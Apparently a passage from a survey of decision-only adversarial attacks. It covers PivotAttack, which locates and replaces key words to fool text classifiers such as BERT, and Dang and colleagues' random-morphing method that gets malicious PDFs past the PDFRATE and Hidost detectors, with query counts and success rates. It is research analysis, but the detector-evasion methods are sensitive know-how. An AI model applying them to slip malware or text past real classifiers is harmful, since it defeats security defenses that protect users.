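*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text and uses queries to find the words the decision depends on. It keeps a small set of words fixed, hides others at random and counts how often the label stays the same. If the label nearly always stays the same, the fixed words are probably the ones that matter, and the attack replaces them. Each query still returns only a yes or no, but the share of yeses is a graded measure that lets the attacker compare sets of words before any change has succeeded.

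Choosing words by this measure uses queries, and with a limit of 100 it improves the attack only modestly. With the measure, the attack succeeded against an older type of network on 16.8% of Yelp reviews and 50.6% of short film reviews. When Liang and colleagues chose the words at random, it succeeded on 13.7% and 46.0%.

Success rates for text attacks are hard to compare between papers. Liang and colleagues report that the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues fooled BERT on only 6.4% of Yelp reviews within 100 queries, while Guo and colleagues report 97% within 200. The extra queries cannot plausibly explain such a large gap. The attack changed 34% of the words in Guo and colleagues' test but only 2% in Liang and colleagues' test, so the two papers probably set very different limits on what counts as a success.

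### PDF malware: progress measured by random changes

A modified malicious file has to keep its harmful function and be accepted by the detector, but it doesn't have to stay close to the original. Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, studied an attacker who gets one bit from the detector and one from a separate test of whether the file still works. The attacker can't use these bits to rank two files that both work and are both rejected.

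Dang and colleagues get a ranking by changing the file at random, one step after another. Let $m$ be the number of steps before the file loses its harmful function, and $r$ the number before the detector accepts it. The score is

$$m - r .$$

If the score is positive, the detector accepted the file before the file broke, so the attacker has evaded detection. If not, a score closer to zero suggests a more promising file. One typical file averaged 42 steps for $m$ and 60 for $r$, giving a score of −18. The attack follows several random sequences of changes, keeps files that still work from the sequences with the best scores, and continues from those.

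The test used 500 malicious files and two research detectors, PDFRATE and Hidost. Against PDFRATE, trying independent random sequences took about 1,048 attempts per file. The search that kept improvements usually took three to six rounds of 20 sequences. Both methods eventually succeeded on every file.

The search with retained progress had a much smaller advantage in detector queries. Dang and colleagues report savings of up to 450 times, but this is relative to a naive method that queries the detector after every change. A better independent search, which tests the file offline first and queries the detector once per sequence, needed only two to four times as many queries as the search with retained progress. Independent sampling is competitive here because an event that happens once in a thousand attempts is far more likely than one with the $10^{-330}$ probability of the cat photograph.

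The gap widened when Dang and colleagues made the detectors stricter and allowed at most 2,500 detector queries per file. The table gives the share of files that evaded detection. It includes an older genetic method that uses the detector's scores.

| Detector | Independent sequences | Method using the detector's scores | Retained progress with decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFRATE, slightly stricter | 91% | 100% | 100% |
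| PDFRATE, much stricter | 5% | 26% | 35% |
| Hidost, stricter | 8% | 50% | 62% |

Keeping improvements mattered more as evasions became rarer, as we would expect from the flat-boundary model. More surprisingly, the attacker that saw only decisions beat the one that saw scores. Dang and colleagues suspect that their measure of progress is more informative than the detector's score because it also reflects how close the file is to breaking. That is plausible, but the two methods also search differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the measure.

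The attack still needed several hundred similar queries for most files, which a service that monitors queries could notice.

Dang and colleagues also describe a case in which their method would not help. Suppose each random change has a fixed chance of breaking the file and a fixed chance of getting it past the detector, with no partial progress toward either. A file that has survived ten changes would then be no closer to evasion than the original. Scores would still differ between sequences of changes, but only by luck, so choosing the sequence with the highest score would be no better than choosing at random.

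The measure works only if a file's score predicts how its descendants will do. Dang and colleagues simulated files that lose both their function and their suspicious features gradually, by about 2% per change. In that simulation, both search methods behaved much as they had against the real detectors.
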